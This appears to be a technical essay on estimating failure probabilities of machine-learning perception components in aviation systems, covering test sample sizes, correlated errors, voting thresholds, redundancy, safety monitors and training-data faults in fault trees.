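A developer who measures a miss rate of 0.1 on a small test set may have been lucky. Pai uses *Hoeffding's inequality* to work out how many images would make that unlikely. For *N* independent samples, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than a tolerance *ε* is at most:

*δ* = 2*e*^(−2*Nε*²)

Solving for the number of samples gives *N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) ÷ 2*ε*².

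Pai sets *δ* to 0.001 and the tolerance to half the gap between the required miss rate and the highest tolerable one, or 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012. The logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.601. Dividing that by 2 × 0.012², or 0.000288, and rounding up gives 26,393 samples. If a network has a miss rate of 0.1 on that many samples, its true miss rate is very probably no higher than 0.112. At that rate, the binomial formula gives about one missed sign in 10,000.

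Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of samples required. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so it usually gives a larger sample size than necessary. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative that needs fewer samples. With the same tolerance and confidence, it would need only about 6,800.

Both figures count *independent* samples from a representative set. Most aviation test sets consist of video, where one frame looks much like the next. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, set aside 3,488 real images, all from nine flights, to test a runway detector. They used no landing sequence for both training and testing, so the model was not tested on near copies of its training images. But the test images still resemble each other, and nine flights can include only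 a limited range of weather.

### Twelve views of one sign

The same problem affects the twelve images in the braking system's window. The aircraft moves about 19 metres in 1.2 seconds, while the sun's position, any dirt on the lens and the fading of the sign stay the same. If the network misses the sign in one image, it is more likely to miss it in the next.

In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve, so the vote has no effect. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

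Real approaches probably lie in between. The table below gives four patterns of misses, all averaging 0.1 per image. The second is based on the invented low-sun event U1 from the fault tree.

| Pattern of misses | Missed signs | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every image independent | 5 in 100,000 | A quarter |
| In 2 approaches out of 100 the network misses every image; in the others it misses 8 per cent | 2 in 100 | 100 times |
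| In 1 approach out of 10 the network misses half the images; in the others it misses 6 per cent | 4 in 100 | 190 times |
| All twelve images hit or miss together | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

In the low-sun case, the problem barely shows in the average. If the network missed images only in low sun, its miss rate would fall to 0.02 and easily meet the requirement, but the system would still miss 2 signs in 100.

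Research on other vehicles suggests that errors do cluster like this. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the internal activity of a 3D object-detection network to predict when the network will fail. It predicted failures up to 1.5 seconds ahead, which is longer than the braking system's whole window, and did so only modestly worse than it recognised current ones. If each failure were independent of the one before, nothing in the present would help predict a failure 1.5 seconds later. The monitor wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because to catch 99 per cent of the failures it would have to raise alarms almost indiscriminately.

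In a stop-sign example from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the car had to recognise the sign with a confidence of at least 0.75 by the time it was 25.55 metres away. In one scenario, the mean confidence at that distance was about 0.05. A vote over several images taken around that point would not have helped much.

### Pai's defence

Pai concedes that the images are correlated, which violates the binomial model's independence assumption, but defends the model because it is used only to set requirements. Developers must then verify the component on realistic, correlated data without using the binomial formula.

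This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives us much less reason to rely on the figure of 0.1. Pai also argues that random errors lie between the best case (always right) and the worst (always wrong), so the derived requirements are the minimum needed and any network that meets them will meet the safety objective. Neither claim holds for the miss rate per image. The table shows that a network can meet the limit of 0.1 and still miss far too many signs. A network can also be adequate while exceeding the limit. If it misses the sign in the six most distant images of every approach but detects it in the six nearest, its miss rate is 0.5, yet the system confirms every sign.

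The method still works because Pai's list of requirements also includes the limit per sign, 2 in 10,000. A developer who tests that limit directly will find the clusters, but may not find them by testing only the miss rate per image, which takes far less work.

Testing the failure rate directly takes many trials. By a standard statistical rule, if a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate below 2 in 10,000, the developer would need about 15,000 separate approaches to No Entry signs with no missed signs. One miss would raise the number to about 24,000. If every image counted as a separate sample, 2,200 approaches could supply 26,393 samples. For a safety objective a hundred times stricter, the developer would need 1.5 million approaches.

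So 0.1 is a useful target for the people who train the network, but the number in the fault tree should come from tests of whole approaches.

### Models that allow for correlation

Some recent work on road vehicles and robots drops the assumption of independence, though none of it deals with a confirmation vote like the braking system's. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models how an error in one module of a self-driving car causes errors in the next. Each upstream error adds the following amount to the rate of downstream errors:

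*α* × *e*^(−*βt*)

Here *t* is the time since the upstream error, *α* is the strength of the immediate effect, and *β* is how quickly the effect fades as new data arrives. If *α* is zero, errors do not propagate. If *β* were, say, 1 per second, the effect would still have 30 per cent of its initial strength after 1.2 seconds, so one error could influence the braking system's entire window. The model describes errors that pass between modules and would need adapting to describe repeated errors by one network.

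*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) takes a simpler approach. Its safety calculation uses the probability that a robot will detect an unsafe area with each new measurement, and the researchers deliberately set that probability low to allow for correlation over time. An aviation developer could easily do the same, but would need data on the correlation to justify how low to set the probability.

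A third possibility is to model the common cause itself. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tests a robot that combines its readings of several features of a scene as if their errors were independent. It adds a random "nuisance event" that corrupts several readings together. When the robot committed to the single most likely state of the scene, it was right as little as 3.8 per cent of the time under heavy corruption. When it kept a set of likely states, the set contained the true one at least 84 per cent of the time. A yes-or-no alert can't return a set of states, but a fault tree can include the nuisance event, as U1 does here. The analyst gives low sun its own probability, then uses separate miss rates for approaches with and without it. This seems the most practical choice for a fault tree, as long as the analyst knows which conditions to include.

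### False alarms and the threshold

Pai's derivation covers only missed signs. Pai suggests handling false detections with a future model that has more than two outcomes per image, but the binomial formula can already give a rough idea of the problem.

Suppose the network reports a sign in 5 per cent of images that contain none, and that these errors are independent. The probability of six or more false detections in a window of twelve images is then about 0.000011, or one false confirmation in 90,000 windows. This rate cannot be compared directly with the rate of one missed sign in 20,000, because the system can miss a sign only when it meets one, about twice per flight, but can raise a false alarm at any time while the aircraft is taxiing.

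If the aircraft taxis for 20 minutes per flight, the software checks about 1,000 windows of 1.2 seconds. At one false confirmation per 90,000 windows, there is one false alert every 90 flights. If each flight lasts four hours, that is one per 360 flight hours, nearly three times the rate of one per 1,000 that the safety objective allows for the whole alert. There will be more false alerts if the software checks a new, overlapping window with every image.

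The table below puts numbers on the trade-off between missed signs and false alarms as the threshold moves. It uses a miss rate of 0.1 and a false-detection rate of 0.05, with independent images:

| Detections needed | Missed signs | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 450 windows |
| 5 of 12 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 5,400 windows |
| 6 of 12 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 90,000 windows |
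| 7 of 12 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2 million windows |
| 8 of 12 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 62 million windows |

Pai's limit for missed signs is 1 in 5,000, so the threshold can be six at most. To keep false alerts within one per 1,000 flight hours, the system can make at most one false confirmation in 250,000 windows, so the threshold must be at least seven. No threshold meets both limits, so the developers would have to improve the network, for example by reducing the false-detection rate to about 0.04. Even then, false alerts alone would use up most of the objective. A threshold of six would have passed an analysis that considered only missed signs.

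Correlation between images makes this worse too, because a reflection that looks like a sign can easily last for a second and cause a false detection in every image. Moving the threshold helps only to the extent that the network's results differ between images. If it always gives the same result for all twelve, the system raises a false alarm in one window out of 20 and misses one sign out of ten at any threshold.

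### Estimates from the bottom up

Pai works down from the safety objective to the network, while other researchers start with a trained network and estimate how often it will fail. Dong and colleagues estimate the *probability of misclassification per random input*, which is essentially Pai's sum. They combine an *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, with evidence of how robust the model is to small changes in an input. They need this evidence because a model that classifies an image correctly may change its answer when a few pixels change. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles.

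Durand and colleagues estimate the failure probability of their runway detector across its operational design domain. They describe each situation by the aircraft's distance from the runway and the angle of its approach path, and assign each combination a probability of occurring. An algorithm then selects informative situations to simulate, fits a simple model of where the detector fails, and weights the failures by how likely those situations are. This method needs far fewer simulations than picking situations at random.

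After 33 rounds, the estimate was 5.8 failures in 1,000, against a requirement of 1 in 10,000 per approach. Durand and colleagues had stopped the algorithm early to show what a developer could do after missing the requirement. The developer could switch on the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. The developer could also improve the model, but should learn only the general character of the failures, since training on the failed test cases would spoil the test.

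However, the estimate is per point, while the requirement is per approach. The algorithm samples single points along an approach, so 5.8 in 1,000 is the chance of failure at a random point. A detector that fails only at long range might fail briefly on every approach and still find the runway in plenty of time. To compare the two figures, the developer needs a rule for how many failed points make a failed approach, and then the correlation between points matters again.

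Dalla Corte faces the same difficulty with the helicopter alignment system and proposes measuring the *exceedance rate*, the share of test inputs whose error is larger than the safety threshold. Dalla Corte limits it to 10 per cent if the worst misleading output would have minor effects and 5 per cent if the effects would be major, less a margin for poorer performance in service. In difficult conditions with little test data, the limits are 15 and 7.5 per cent. Dalla Corte chose these limits as ambitious but achievable. Unlike Pai's 0.1, they do not follow from a safety objective.

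An exceedance rate of 5 per cent is high for a system in continuous use. If the helicopter system produces five outputs per second, it makes 18,000 predictions in an hour, and 900 of them may be too far off. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many bad outputs in a row it takes to mislead the pilot. If one is enough, at least one failure per hour is practically certain. If it takes eight, or 1.6 seconds of bad guidance, and the errors are independent, the probability of a failure is less than one in a million per flight hour.

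But the errors are very unlikely to be independent. The helicopter's network bases each prediction on the last 60 samples of flight data, so two successive predictions share 59 samples. An unusual gust could affect the network's input for 12 seconds. Dalla Corte lists such correlation as a source of uncertainty, and presents the conversion to flight hours only as a possible future development because it requires the events to be independent.

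## Faults in the design of the system

The design branch of the braking system's tree has only two entries so far: an image size too coarse for a distant sign (D1) and a network too simple to tell the sign from similar shapes (D2). Developers can make many other design mistakes, and the software usually still runs. The table below extends the branch with invented examples. The *loss function* in D5 is the formula that scores a network's mistakes during training. Training adjusts the parameters to lower that score.

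| Event | Design fault | False reading | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | The requirement asks for an alert but sets no minimum distance | The alert comes too late | The system passes all its tests, but recorded alerts come less than 66 metres from the sign |
| D4 | The operational design domain leaves out night taxiing | Missed signs at night | The misses occur in a condition that the domain does not list |
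| D5 | The loss function counts a missed sign as no worse than a false detection | Missed signs | The network misses signs even in its training images, and retraining with a heavier penalty for misses helps |
| D6 | The flight software resizes the video differently from the training software | Missed signs or false alarms | The same video produces different images in the two versions |
| D7 | The confirmation threshold is wrong | Missed signs if it is too high, false alarms if it is too low | Most of the detections are right, but their number falls on the wrong side of the threshold |
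| D8 | The developers rounded the network's parameters to fit the flight computer | Missed signs or false alarms | The same image produces different outputs on the training and flight computers |
| D9 | Nothing checks the network's output | Any wrong output reaches the crew | The tree has cut sets with a single member |

### Requirements and operating conditions

D3 is hard to find by testing, because testers check the system against the same faulty requirement. Analysts can find it on paper by applying a list of guidewords to each output. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists omission, commission (an output when none is due), early, late and value. Asking what happens if the alert is late would expose the missing distance.

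The runway sign classifier has a gap of this kind. Dmitriev and colleagues first built it to display signs to the pilot, then upgraded it to warn the crew or apply the brakes without changing the operational requirements. Those requirements call for images taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign. At the braking system's 30 knots, an aircraft covers 16 metres in about one second, and Pai allows three seconds for the pilot's reaction alone. A network could therefore meet the requirements and still warn a fast-taxiing crew too late.

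The same requirements list morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk, but not night. An omission like this can cause a complete miss, where the network detects nothing even though the sensors are working. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, analyse this failure in a hypothetical landing aid that finds runway lights and markings in fog. Training bad enough to cause it seems unrealistic to them, so they suspect a poorly defined operational design domain.

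The dataset also needs to cover combinations of conditions, not just each condition separately. The sign classifier's requirements name three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations, and the dataset that Dmitriev and colleagues traced to the requirements has only 552 images, too few to cover them all. *AutoODD* (2025) warns that some failures emerge only under particular combinations of conditions. For example, a network that works in snow by day and in clear weather at dusk may still fail in snow at dusk. The paper describes an automated search for such gaps in coverage and applies it to a system that detects other aircraft.

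### What the model is able to learn, and what it is told to learn

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) separates three sources of error in a trained model. *Approximation error* arises because even the best version of the chosen model can't match the true function. *Estimation error* arises because the training data are only a sample. *Optimisation error* arises because training doesn't find the best available parameters.

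Approximation and optimisation errors come from design choices, and both can show up on the training images. If a network does badly on its training images, more images of the same kind are unlikely to help. Retraining from several random starting points helps to distinguish approximation errors from optimisation errors. If some runs do much better than others, the model is capable of the task and the training procedure is at fault.

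In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) train networks to reproduce large tables of collision-avoidance advice, such as "turn left" or "climb". Because they train on every entry in the tables, there is no estimation error at those entries, and any mistakes there must come from the design.

The networks that advise on turns had error rates 10 to 100 times higher than those for climbing and descending. This is partly because the turn networks had far fewer entries to train on. Christensen and colleagues also blame the way angles enter the network. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, but the numbers are at opposite ends of the scale. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine would remove this jump in values, though they have not yet tried it.

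The second design choice was what the networks should learn. The tables give a score to every possible manoeuvre, and the system recommends the one with the highest score. Suppose "climb" scores 0.51 and "descend" 0.50. A network that outputs 0.50 and 0.51 has almost no error under a loss function that measures distance from the true scores, but it recommends the wrong manoeuvre. Christensen and colleagues got much better results by training networks only to identify the highest-scoring manoeuvre. For the smaller networks, this cut the typical share of mistakes by a factor of at least ten.

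A larger network does not always fix D2. Networks with three to five hidden layers (the layers of calculation between input and output) gave the best results, and adding more layers made the results worse.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

Developers train networks on powerful computers and then shrink them to run on an aircraft. They remove parameters that seem to matter little (*pruning*) and store the rest with fewer digits (*quantisation*). Forsberg and colleagues add that some AI chips tolerate small arithmetic errors to save power, so designers need to know whether their chip does this.

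Such changes matter most when the network's score is close to the detection threshold. If the network reports a sign whenever its score exceeds 0.5, a shift from 0.504 to 0.498 turns a detection into a miss. A clear sign with a score of 0.95 would still be detected after the same shift, so average accuracy may hardly change even as detection of faint and distant signs gets worse.

Developers can run the same recorded images on both computers and compare the outputs. Dmitriev and colleagues mention this test for the sign classifier, but they tested only the original models. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that testing software and hardware items separately can't establish whether the flight version still matches the trained one, so developers have to check the integrated system.

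Software that processes a network's output also has limits. Fenn and colleagues discuss software from the car industry that enlarges the box drawn around each detected object, so that the box is certain to contain the whole object. This guarantee does not cover objects that the network misses, because they have no box to enlarge.

### Architectures and their gates

An architecture can stop a wrong output before it reaches the crew, but often at the price of losing some right ones. The four main arrangements affect the gates as follows:

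| Architecture | A wrong output gets through if | The output is lost if |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The channel is wrong | The channel stops |
| Three channels with a majority vote | At least two are wrong in the same way | No two agree |
| Learned channel checked by a conventional one | Both are wrong in the same way | Either stops, or they disagree |
| Learned channel with a safety monitor | The channel is wrong AND the monitor accepts its output | The channel stops OR the monitor rejects its output |

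In a single channel, the learned component carries the whole safety requirement. Fenn and colleagues consider this acceptable only where the requirement is minimal.

A vote looks like a large improvement. Suppose three channels each give a wrong yes or no once in 1,000 times, independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two channels are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

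3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

If three channels each have an error probability of 0.001 and their errors are independent, a majority vote fails with a probability of about 3 in a million. If a tenth of each channel's errors have a cause that affects all three at once, these shared errors have a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, and voting cannot remove them. The independent errors, now 0.0009 per channel, add only 2.4 in a million. The system is then wrong about 34 times as often as it would be if all errors were independent.

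In the tree, the shared cause and the voting gate are both inputs to an OR gate. Adding two more channels would reduce the independent part of the error probability to almost zero but leave the shared part at 1 in 10,000. To keep the shared part below 3 in a million, the designers would have to ensure that no more than 0.3 per cent of each channel's errors are shared.

Ordinary sensors can fail this way too. In 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan during a low-speed check. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding its angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze in flight. Sensors 1 and 2 stuck at almost identical positions, according to the official report quoted by Code7700. A majority vote does not protect against this, because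 the two frozen sensors agree and the working one looks faulty.

### Whether different networks fail on different inputs

Three cameras, each feeding a copy of the same network, protect against a broken camera or dirt on one lens. They protect much less against performance insufficiencies, because the copies share the same weaknesses and the cameras film the same scene in the same light.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to measure how often one network fails on the same object in images from several cameras. They mounted the cameras 30 centimetres apart on a car. With the centre camera alone, the network made errors on about 19 per cent of objects, counting both misses and false detections. With three cameras, all three were wrong on about 13 per cent. If the errors had been independent and equally common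 in each camera, the figure would have been 0.7 per cent.

When Nagao and Machida instead ran three different networks on the centre camera's images, all three were wrong on about 7 per cent. The comparison slightly overstates the side cameras' errors, because Nagao and Machida scored those cameras against the centre camera's view, and some of the errors came from the shifted viewpoint. But 7 per cent is still far from the rate that independent errors would give.

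Choosing networks with different designs helped on average, but not reliably. SSD, the least accurate of the five networks in the main experiment, was in both the best and the worst of the 21 pairs tested. It shared errors with FCOS on 7 per cent of objects and with YOLOv5n, also a different design, on 16 per cent. The second figure was slightly higher than for any pair within the YOLO family. A designer couldn't have predicted this from the networks' names and would have had to measure each pair.

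The voting rule can also cancel any benefit from diversity among the networks. A majority vote of three networks scored 0.560 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.588 scored by the best of the three on its own.

Engineers knew about shared errors long before neural networks. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) concludes from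 research on conventional software that diversity can bring significant gains, but usually much smaller ones than if failures were independent.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found the strongest correlations between learned models that share an algorithm, training data or an underlying foundation model. Using different suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

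Physically different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, might do better, because fog that hides a sign from a camera may not affect radar. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that networks' errors can be correlated even when the data come from different sources, but cautions that this result does not carry over directly to such sensors. Radar would not help with a No Entry sign, because it can't read one.

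### A conventional check on a learned channel

If networks share weaknesses, the second channel could work without machine learning. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes this for driverless freight trains. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The train reacts if either detects an obstacle, so both must fail for an obstacle to be missed (an AND gate), but one failure is enough to cause a false alarm (an OR gate). This design suits a train because it can stop safely almost anywhere, unlike an aircraft on final approach.

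They assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. Multiplying gives 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 for a pair. They then combine three such pairs, and the train stops unless all three agree. At two obstacles or episodes of degraded images per day, the rate of undetected ones is:

2 ÷ 24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

Assuming that the six channels fail independently, the calculated result is below the limit of 10⁻⁷ by a factor of almost 300. The limit allows about one undetected obstacle in 830,000 encounters. If a shared cause, such as an obstacle the same colour as the track bed, makes all six channels miss an obstacle more often than that, the design exceeds the limit however good the channels are otherwise.

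Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence. For each image, they identify the pixels that mattered most to each channel's decision, then test statistically whether the two sets are related. This seems a weak substitute for counting joint failures, because two channels can rely on different parts of the same blurred object and both miss it. Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that the European rail standard gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, so their argument would need a different standard.

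A conventional check can also use stored data. The landing aid that Forsberg and colleagues describe compares each detected light or marking with a database of what is at that runway, and ignores anything that does not match. For the crew to get a wrong reference point, the network must be wrong AND the database entry must be corrupt or out of date. The check is strong against invented objects, but it could still fail if an error in the aircraft's estimated position made a light match a similar one in the database, for example on a parallel runway. The tree should therefore include that position error as a common cause. The check does not catch missed detections, and the pilot loses the use of every object it wrongly rejects.

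Christensen and colleagues' design looks similar, but its fault tree has different gates. Their networks give the right advice for at least 97 per cent of the entries in the full table, and a small lookup table holds the correct advice for the rest. The system consults the small table first and uses the network only if that table has no entry. Since only one of them answers each input, neither checks the other, and a mistake in either reaches the output. Fenn and colleagues made the same point about an earlier version of this design, calling it effectively a single channel.

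The developers check the network's safety by comparing its output with the correct answer at every point of a grid, which they can do because a full table of correct answers exists. But the grid for turns has only 41 bearings, one every 9 degrees, and a real intruder will usually be between two of them. No comparable table exists for camera images, so a network that reads them cannot be checked this way.

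### Safety monitors and the runway sign classifier

A safety monitor judges whether an output is acceptable without having to produce the right answer. In conventional avionics, designers can develop a simple monitor to level A and the complicated function it checks to level C. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this arrangement transfers easily to machine learning. It requires the monitor to catch all the function's failures in all operating conditions, and nobody can list every way a neural network can fail. Most networks also have no "don't know" output, according to *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), so the monitor has to detect problems without a warning from the network.

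If the monitor receives the same pre-processed images as the network, a pre-processing fault such as D6 can cause errors in both. Designers can give the monitor a separate sensor for a condition known to cause trouble, such as low light, but this helps only with conditions they have thought of.

The runway sign classifier's monitor compares two networks, and its developers went to some lengths to make them different:

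| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which detects signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions, then classifies them |
| Image-processing core | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people also built the two networks. The monitor passes on the first network's result only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. To compare the locations, it divides the area where the two networks' bounding boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover. The result ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

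Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32, which allows two boxes of equal size to count as agreeing even when they are offset sideways by half their width. They chose this value to keep the output available more than 95 per cent of the time, so it is based on how often the networks disagree rather than on how large an error would be dangerous. This may be harmless if the sign's position is only shown on a display, but a system that brakes according to that position would need a threshold derived from the stopping distance.

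To reach level C, the developers had to address 23 objectives beyond those for level D. They met 14 directly and four by testing the models without the flight hardware. They used the architecture to justify the remaining five, which include tracing the software's detailed behaviour to its requirements and showing that the tests cover all of it. Nobody knows how to do either for a neural network. The case for level C therefore depends heavily on the two networks not making the same mistake.

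Dmitriev and colleagues measured how far the two networks' bounding boxes diverge, not how often both networks misread the same sign. Two networks can differ by a few pixels on every ordinary sign and still both misread a faded one. Both sets of training images also follow the same data requirements, with the same three airports and no night images, so darkness is a plausible common cause of failure despite all the differences in the table. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a network used for taxiing mistook runway markings for the centre line, and disagreement within a group of networks did not accurately predict when the system would fail.

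Regulators may not accept Dmitriev and colleagues' reduction in assurance level. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues could reply that their reduction is based on dissimilar channels and a monitor, but they would probably need data on shared errors to make that persuasive.

### Whether a higher assurance level means fewer errors

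A stricter assurance level requires more reviews, more independent checks and better records. These catch mistakes such as mismatched pre-processing or a wrongly converted model, and removing such a mistake lowers the error rate.

Much of a network's error does not come from mistakes in following the development process. A team can follow every step correctly and the network can still have estimation error, because its training images are only a sample. If few of those images show low sun, adding a second reviewer will not help the network read signs against it unless the process includes a step that counts such images. More rigorous testing can keep poor models out of service, which improves the overall quality of the models that fly, but it does not improve any individual model.

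Regulators are divided on how much assurance should depend on the learning process and how much on the finished model. EASA's definition of learning assurance requires developers both to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the component reaches a specified performance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the industry's draft standard emphasises the process over the finished model. The agency wants applicants to measure properties of the deployed system, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

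The FAA's concern seems justified, at least for fault trees. An analyst can't convert "developed to level C" into a probability for the event "the network misses the sign". The analyst has to get that probability by testing the network, and the probability under a voting gate by testing the channels together on the same inputs.

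## Faults in the training data

A network with a good architecture, converted to the flight computer without error, can still miss signs because the images it learned from were wrong or incomplete. The tree for the braking system has two such events so far, wrong labels (T1) and the low sun that the training images hardly cover (U1). A fuller branch starts with an AND gate, because developers test a network before it flies and a data fault reaches the crew only if the tests miss it.

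- A network with a data fault enters service (AND)
  - The network learned the wrong thing (OR)
    - T1: many training images carry the wrong label
    - T2: the training images leave out a condition, such as night
    - T3: a rare situation appears in too few images
    - T4: simulated images differ from what the camera films
    - T5: something irrelevant accompanies the signs in the training images, and the network relies on it
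  - The tests did not reveal it (OR)
    - T6: the test images overlap with the training images
    - T1 to T5 again: the test images have the same fault

The repeated events in the fault tree are common causes. If a team films only by day and then splits its images into a training set and a test set, neither set contains night images. The AND gate then gives no protection, because the same omission causes both of its input faults.

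### Networks trained without the night

Paul and colleagues report the clearest measurements of a missing condition (T2). Their runway alignment system used images and networks that other researchers had published. The images come from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, where a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B took one picture per second as the aircraft moved along a runway at Grant County International Airport. Separate sets cover morning, afternoon, overcast skies and night.

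The networks' creators wanted to analyse them with a formal verification tool, so they kept the images very small. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the rest to a greyscale image of 128 by 256 pixels, and divided it into 128 squares. For each square they kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels, which left an image of 8 by 16 pixels. They then shifted the values so that every image had the same average brightness.

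Four networks each learned from about 45,000 images of one condition. A fifth learned from all 179,327. The loss combines the mean squared errors of each network's two outputs, sideways distance and angle, so lower is better:

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
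| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The three daytime conditions are nearly interchangeable, but the afternoon network's loss is 21 times higher at night than in the afternoon. A team that had only afternoon images would have measured a loss of 3.3 on its test set and missed the problem at night.

The most informative comparison for the fault tree is between the afternoon network and the night network, both tested at night. They trained on almost the same number of images, for the same number of passes, and had average losses of 68.9 and 21.6 respectively. They differ mainly in the kind of image they trained on, so the missing night images account for more than two thirds of the afternoon network's average loss at night. The network trained on everything had an even lower loss, but it also had four times as many images, so the kind of image may not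 explain all of its improvement.

T2 cannot be the whole explanation, however. The network trained on everything had 45,000 night images, but its loss at night is still 15.7, four to six times its daytime losses. The table doesn't show what else causes this. Perhaps 8 by 16 pixels are too few at night, when the brightest pixels are probably lamps instead of painted markings. That would be a design fault like D1. The network might also be too small (D2), or training might have stopped before reaching the best parameters. Image size alone cannot explain the night network's loss of 21.6, since the network trained on everything had a lower loss on images of the same size.

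A loss of about 15 on the night *training* images would suggest a fault in the design, while a much lower loss would suggest a shortage of night images. Until someone checks, the tree should include both a data event and a design event under "wrong correction at night".

An analyst also cannot enter 15.7 in the tree as a probability. A loss of 16 could mean that the estimated position is 4 metres off for every image, or that it is 20 metres off for one image in 25 and perfect for the rest. With a tolerance of 5 metres, the failure probability is zero in the first case and 4 per cent in the second. All the images show the same runway, so even the low daytime losses provide little evidence about performance on any other runway.

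A similar drop occurs with real photographs. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, trained a detector on 1,000 daytime photographs from 19 American airports and tested it on photographs from eight others. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 100, it scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night. Detectors that also learned from 10,000 simulated images, half of them night scenes, scored between 42 and 44 on the night photographs.

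That is a large gain, but the night scenes may not account for all of it. The simulated images also came from 199 airports, and the extra variety might have helped at night by itself. Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a detector trained on simulated daytime images alone. Even the best of these detectors scored 67.5 by day and 43.8 at night, so here too night remained difficult after the developers had filled the gap in the training data.

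### Two bad flights

An early case from flight testing involves sensor readings instead of images. In *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data*, de Silva, Callaham and colleagues (2020) built a monitor for an aircraft sensor that often failed. A learned model predicts the sensor's next reading, largely by averaging its current reading with those of three similar sensors. The monitor tracks how far the real readings are from the predictions, and a decision tree (a learned series of yes-or-no rules, unrelated to a fault tree) determines whether the sensor has failed.

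The researchers had 21 flights, with readings 20 times per second. They trained the monitor on six and tested it on the other 15. It usually detected a failure within 12 seconds and raised few false alarms, but two flights went badly:

| Flight | Result | What de Silva and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | The monitor missed the failure completely, for 11,690 readings (about 10 minutes) | Sensor 25, in use on all the other flights, was inactive throughout |
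| 19 | The monitor gave 59,809 false alarms (about 50 minutes of readings) | Sensor 2 persistently disagreed with sensor 10, one of the similar sensors |

Sensor 25 is close to an on-off signal that shows when to collect measurements from sensor 2. It does not indicate whether sensor 2 is healthy or broken, yet it was the decision tree's second most important input, with about a fifth of the total weight. Flight 16 therefore seems to combine two data faults. The training flights never included an inactive sensor 25 (T2), and the decision tree relied on a signal that happened to be useful in those flights (T5). De Silva and colleagues suggest training a separate model for flights without sensor 25, but they had only one such flight to train it on.

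The monitor was still 96 per cent accurate on flight 16 because sensor 2 worked for most of the flight. Summarising the monitor's performance as a percentage of correct readings would have hidden its failure at its only task.

The cause of the alarms on flight 19 is less certain. De Silva and colleagues suspect, but do not establish, that sensor 10 malfunctioned for a time. This explanation fits the design, because sensor 10 is one of the four sensors in the average. A fault in it shifts the prediction for sensor 2, and the monitor flags the wrong sensor. If sensor 10 did malfunction, the cause was faulty input during the flight, not a fault in the training data. Whether the alarms were false also depends on the top event. They might have been correct for a monitor meant to report a fault in *any* of the sensors.

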